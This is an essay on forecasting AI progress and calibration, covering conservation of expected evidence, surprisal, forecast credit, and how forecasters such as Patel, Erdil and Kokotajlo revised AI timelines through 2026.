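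The sceptic is right about the record so far, but Simon and colleagues have good reason to think it will improve, since few sciences can measure their subject so completely. Even if they succeed, though, they will settle less than their paper's title suggests. They leave the question of what a network's computations mean to mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits inside trained networks, and compare their own field to physics and interpretability to biology. The review adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network. Researchers with a finished theory might be able to derive Kaplan's exponent, and perhaps predict whether the bend of 2026 will last, but still be unable to predict whether the next model can find flaws in encryption.

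### What an explanation would have changed

An explanation can make a result feel less surprising, as Foster and Keane's experiments suggest, but it changes what someone should have expected only if they could have had it beforehand. Imagine a forecaster in January 2020 who gives a 5 percent chance to a larger GPT-2 learning usefully from examples in its prompt, and a 5 percent chance to its getting every two-digit sum right. Now give this person the 2022 paper on induction heads. They might reasonably raise the first figure to 60 percent, which cuts its surprisal from 4.3 bits to 0.7. They would have little reason to touch the second. (The percentages are invented, but it is hard to find anything in the paper that bears on arithmetic.)

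Deeper knowledge would shrink that remainder, but as Turing's reply makes clear, somebody would still have to work out the consequences. For a large model, the quickest way is usually to run it, which is impossible before it has been trained. Researchers found induction heads, the trigonometry of the 113-hour clock and Claude's way of adding by taking apart networks that already existed. A scaling curve can be applied to a model nobody has built, but it gives only an average. Van Adrichem and colleagues got furthest in predicting the abilities of larger models by giving small ones hints and fitting a curve to their scores, without explaining how any of the models solved a problem.

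## What follows from having been surprised?

Since nobody can work out most of a new model's abilities before training it, forecasters will keep seeing unexpected results. Someone whose estimates have been too low several times may want to raise the next one. Whether they should depends partly on a rule that follows from the definition of probability.

### The direction of your next change of mind

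Take a hypothesis H and some evidence E that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

A person's current belief equals the right-hand side of the second line, which is the average of the two beliefs they could end up with, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.

Dana, the imaginary forecaster, was 50 percent sure that scaling continues. She would raise that to 90 percent after a score of 60 or more, lower it to 9.2 percent after a lower score, and keep it at 50 percent after a withdrawal. The average of these three percentages, weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was, is 50 percent. If the average had been 60 percent, she should already have been 60 percent sure.

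Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described accusers who took an evil life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. But if a good life is evidence of guilt, an evil life has to be evidence of innocence. People who followed only one case would hear only half of this reasoning, which is why, Yudkowsky says, scientists write down their predictions in advance. A person who takes smooth benchmark curves as proof that AI is predictable, but blames jagged ones on bad benchmarks, makes the same mistake as the accusers.

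The rule applies to the average change in a forecast, which can differ from the most likely change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1 percent chance each month that AI will solve a certain problem, or 11.4 percent over a year. After a month without a solution, the chance for the rest of the year falls to 10.5 percent. At the start, then, the forecaster has a 99 percent chance of becoming slightly more pessimistic after a month and a 1 percent chance of becoming certain. So a forecast that drifts steadily one way doesn't show that the forecaster is irrational.

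People can also coherently expect evidence to change someone else's mind. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in economic theory, proves that under certain conditions Anne expects better evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own. Bob can likewise expect it to bring Anne's closer to his. Christiano and Yudkowsky could each have sensibly expected the other to move toward his own view.

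### Five results above the median

A forecaster's median is the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. If the medians are sound and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five results in a row land above them is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. A forecaster with that record should suspect their medians were too low.

Correlation between the outcomes weakens that inference. Suppose the forecaster set all five medians in January, believing a fast year and a slow year equally likely. In a fast year each result has an 80 percent chance of beating its median, and in a slow year a 20 percent chance. Each result therefore has a 50 percent chance overall of beating its median, as it should, but the chance that all five do is (0.8^5 + 0.2^5)/2, or about 1 in 6. If the results always moved together, it would be 1 in 2. Benchmark scores are often correlated, as they were in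 the persuasion tournament.

Correlation between outcomes doesn't excuse repeated misses when the forecasts are made one after another. If the forecaster sees each result before setting the next median, and makes full use of it, the next result has an even chance of landing above the new median. The chance of five in a row landing above is then 1 in 32. A forecaster who is too low year after year therefore has more to explain than one who was too low on five benchmarks in the same year. Cotra put the word "again" in the title of her March 2026 post about underestimating AI. She also revised her forecast ten months before its deadline, as a forecaster should when she comes to expect a higher result.

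### How much credit does a good forecast earn?

Suppose Ana gave a result a 50 percent chance, Ben gave it 5 percent, and it happened. The result favours Ana's view over Ben's by a factor of ten (0.50/0.05). An outsider who had trusted them equally should now be 91 percent confident that Ana has the better view, but one who had favoured Ben by 20 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1.

Ana earns that factor only if she stated her forecast beforehand, as Yudkowsky demanded of people who said GPT-3 hadn't surprised them. If she announces her 50 percent afterwards, the outsider has to consider how likely she was to say so without having believed it. If people who didn't expect the result are just as likely to say they expected it as people who did, her claim is no evidence that she expected it.

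Ana's failed forecasts count too. Each time she gives an event a 50 percent chance, Ben gives it 5 percent, and it doesn't happen, Ben gains a factor of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Four such events give him a factor of about 13, which more than cancels Ana's gain from her success.

Forecasters get less credit for a vague forecast than they might have for a precise one. Before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a speaker on an Epoch AI podcast said, "I would not be that surprised" to see AI solve it within five years. If a proof found by a person working with AI counts as AI solving it, the speaker deserves six times as much credit as someone who said 5 percent if the remark meant 30 percent, but only twice as much if it meant 10 percent. The speaker expected more than many people did, but without a stated probability we can't tell how much more.

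A forecaster can also be right about an outcome and wrong about how it would happen. In 2009 Yudkowsky took the prospect of superhuman AI much more seriously than Aaronson did. But Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, and that neither of them foresaw what bigger neural networks would do. The progress since then supports Yudkowsky's view that people should have taken the prospect seriously, but not the theory that AI would come from discovering a key.

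### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from fitting one already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought it did, and John Stuart Mill thought it didn't.

The argument for prediction is that someone who knows the answer can adjust a theory until it fits. Barnett's graph of perplexity has this weakness because he chose the measure after seeing the results.

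The opposing argument is that how much a fact supports a theory can't depend on whether the fact was known first. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for it. The theory had no adjustable number he could have set to get the right answer. If a physicist who had never heard of the problem had written down the same equations, Mercury's orbit would have supported them just as well.

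I don't think these arguments really conflict. The theorist's freedom to make the theory fit is what matters, and the date of the prediction is a clue to it. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a law to small Delphi models and used it to "predict" the score of a larger one that already existed. They had left that score out of the fit, so they couldn't have adjusted the law's constants to match it, and a reader can check this because the method is written down. Nobody can check what a person was thinking in 2019 in the same way, so for people the date matters a great deal.

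### Three lessons people have drawn

One lesson is to follow trends more boldly. Nardo credits the best AI forecasters with taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a 2025 talk, the speaker extended a seven-month doubling time to predict that models could do a full day's intellectual work, half the time, in early 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about a year ahead of that prediction, although the lower error bound was 5.3 hours. By that estimate, progress was faster than the trend, but extending the trend was still far more accurate than assuming that models would not improve.

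Boldness doesn't help anyone choose which trend to extend, however. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated when AI would be able to do all the work that people can do remotely. No benchmark measures this, so he used the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA. He put the world's wages for remote work at roughly $20 trillion a year and calculated when NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing by the same percentage, but centuries if it kept growing by the same number of dollars, as it had since early 2023. His own median estimate, about 20 years, came from a curve between the two.

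A trend can also continue after the quantity it tracks stops being useful. Cotra points out that most projects that take a month or more are collections of shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might be able to divide up and complete much larger projects, and a time horizon would no longer be a good measure of their limits.

Some people want to go further and never guess too low. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Noam Brown says he doesn't want to be "in a situation again where we underestimate the AI". This may be a wise policy for safety planning, since being unprepared could do much more harm than preparing too early. But it is a mistake as a forecasting method, because a forecaster whose median estimates are sound will still guess too low about half the time.

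A second lesson is to widen one's uncertainty in both directions. Cotra's January forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. If her beliefs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she gave only about a 1 percent chance to more than 100 hours, which she came to expect in March. Doubling the width of the curve would have raised that chance to about 12 percent and cut the surprisal from 6.7 bits to 3.1. But it would also have halved the probability of results close to 24 hours, adding one bit of surprisal whenever such a result occurred.

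Widening a forecast equally on both sides is an easy hedge for someone who doubts the trend, but it does little to correct a long run of underestimates, because it leaves the median unchanged.

Aaronson draws a third lesson from his 2009 remark that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. He thought he was being radically uncertain, but he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change. He now holds that ignorance is no excuse for assuming that "everything will stay basically the same", and thinks most of the world made the same mistake about Covid in early 2020.

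A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose someone in 2009 thought superhuman AI could take anywhere from ten years to ten thousand, and spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in the wait was equally likely. They would have given it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029. That chance is high enough to be worth preparing for, and the estimate doesn't depend on any trend.

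The forecast record gives less support to the lesson if people take it to mean that they should usually predict change. The no-change rule beat the typical participant in the persuasion tournament, despite failing badly on MATH. "No change" is often a good forecast, but it needs a probability and a reason like any other. One commenter on Aaronson's post, Mark Srednicki, did better than most sceptics by naming a test. In December 2023 he saw no sign that human-level AI was close, and his test was whether a program could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem given only the elementary facts the proof needs. Less than three years later Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is much harder, though without Srednicki's restriction on what the program may know.

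### The next surprise may look obvious too

All three lessons are about quantities that somebody has thought to forecast, but the essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* is about developments that people leave out of their forecasts and later feel they should have seen coming.

Its first example is Covid. The essay's author had expected lockdowns to make a larger difference between countries than they did, having overlooked that people would stay home voluntarily once they read about crowded hospitals. Discussions of AI had a similar gap. People debated whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet, but few considered that companies would connect steadily improving AI to the internet themselves because it was profitable. Many people who expected something like ChatGPT's abilities also did not expect it to change public opinion about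 the risks.

Each forecast was reasonable on a narrow measure but assumed that the rest of the world wouldn't react. The essay recommends writing out detailed scenarios and checking whether the people in them behave believably. This seems sensible, although *AI 2027* was such a scenario and still got China's AI companies wrong.

The author admits that the feeling of having missed something obvious may be hindsight bias, but one reply suggests that it wasn't only that. A commenter pointed to a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy and a 2018 chapter by Sotala, which had discussed the financial pressure to release increasingly capable AI. Another reader, who had bought the book containing the chapter, joked that Sotala had hidden it in chapter 22. So somebody had foreseen at least one of these developments, but people who would have wanted to know hadn't read about it.

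Expecting to be surprised is compatible with the rule about changes of mind. A person can be sure that something will surprise them next year without knowing whether it will make AI seem more or less advanced. They can leave some probability for outcomes they haven't thought of, but they can't use a future surprise to adjust a forecast until they know what it is.

### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, publicly changed his mind in 2026. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he had argued that being unable to learn on the job badly limited language models. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028,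 and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) calls the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update". He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

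Patel's argument depends on a comparison between mathematics and AI research. He accepts Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without doing so. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works, so persistently trying out well-defined ideas should be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

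In a November 2026 conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could speed up progress enormously without much more computing power and data. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

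Kokotajlo's dates have also moved, though he has not answered quite the same question each time. The earliest figures here come from *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when he still worked at OpenAI. The 2026 interview is by Rodriguez and Cox.

| Person | When | Event | Median or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | *AI Timelines* | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years away |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI can do literally all remote work | About 2045 |
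| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | *AI Timelines* | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years away |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 interview | AI research fully automated | End of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns white-collar jobs as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

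Erdil had already offered a reason why AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 should move him less than it moved Patel. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation company Mechanize, appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to master things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, before things people find easy, such as picking up a cup. On their view, rapid progress in mathematics was to be expected and was little evidence of what AI could do in ordinary work.

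But Erdil had also said in that interview that reasoning models had produced no interesting new combinations of ideas from different fields, which he found remarkable given how much knowledge they contained. Patel had long been puzzled by the same thing, and he now believes that AI is making such combinations in mathematics on a large scale. The evidence should have changed both their views on that narrower point.

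The mathematical results could decide between the two men's larger views only if each man had said beforehand how likely the results were if AI research could soon accelerate itself, and how likely if shortages of computing power and data would prevent it. Neither man published such probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose they had agreed on 60 percent and 50 percent for solving Navier–Stokes. A solution would then favour rapid acceleration by only 1.2 to 1, and would raise a 15 percent belief in it to about 17 percent. If they had also agreed on 70 percent and 30 percent for a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, that doubling would raise the same 15 percent belief to about 29 percent.

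They did leave some usable tests. In 2025 Besiroglu said it would be "a substantial update" if AI could finish an unfamiliar new game from the online shop Steam. He also said $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not be a huge update, but $500 billion would be. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, so success should barely change his mind, while a clear failure should make him more doubtful about fast progress. The forecast for 2029 will be more informative. If the intelligence explosion happens by then, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo over Erdil by at least 2.5 to 1, and otherwise it will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1.

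Patel's earlier bets are still unresolved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel maintains that weak learning makes today's models less productive and that they can't yet automate all white-collar work. He did change his view of how soon AI could do AI research, but he had made no bet on that in his 2025 essay.

### How to report a surprise

Disputes like this one would be easier to settle if people reported surprises in a standard form. A full report names the forecaster, the date, the measured outcome, the deadline and the probability, then gives the result and any belief it should change. For the Olympiad bet, it would read:

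In 2022 Paul Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025, which was a surprisal of 3.6 bits under his forecast. He had said beforehand that such a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.
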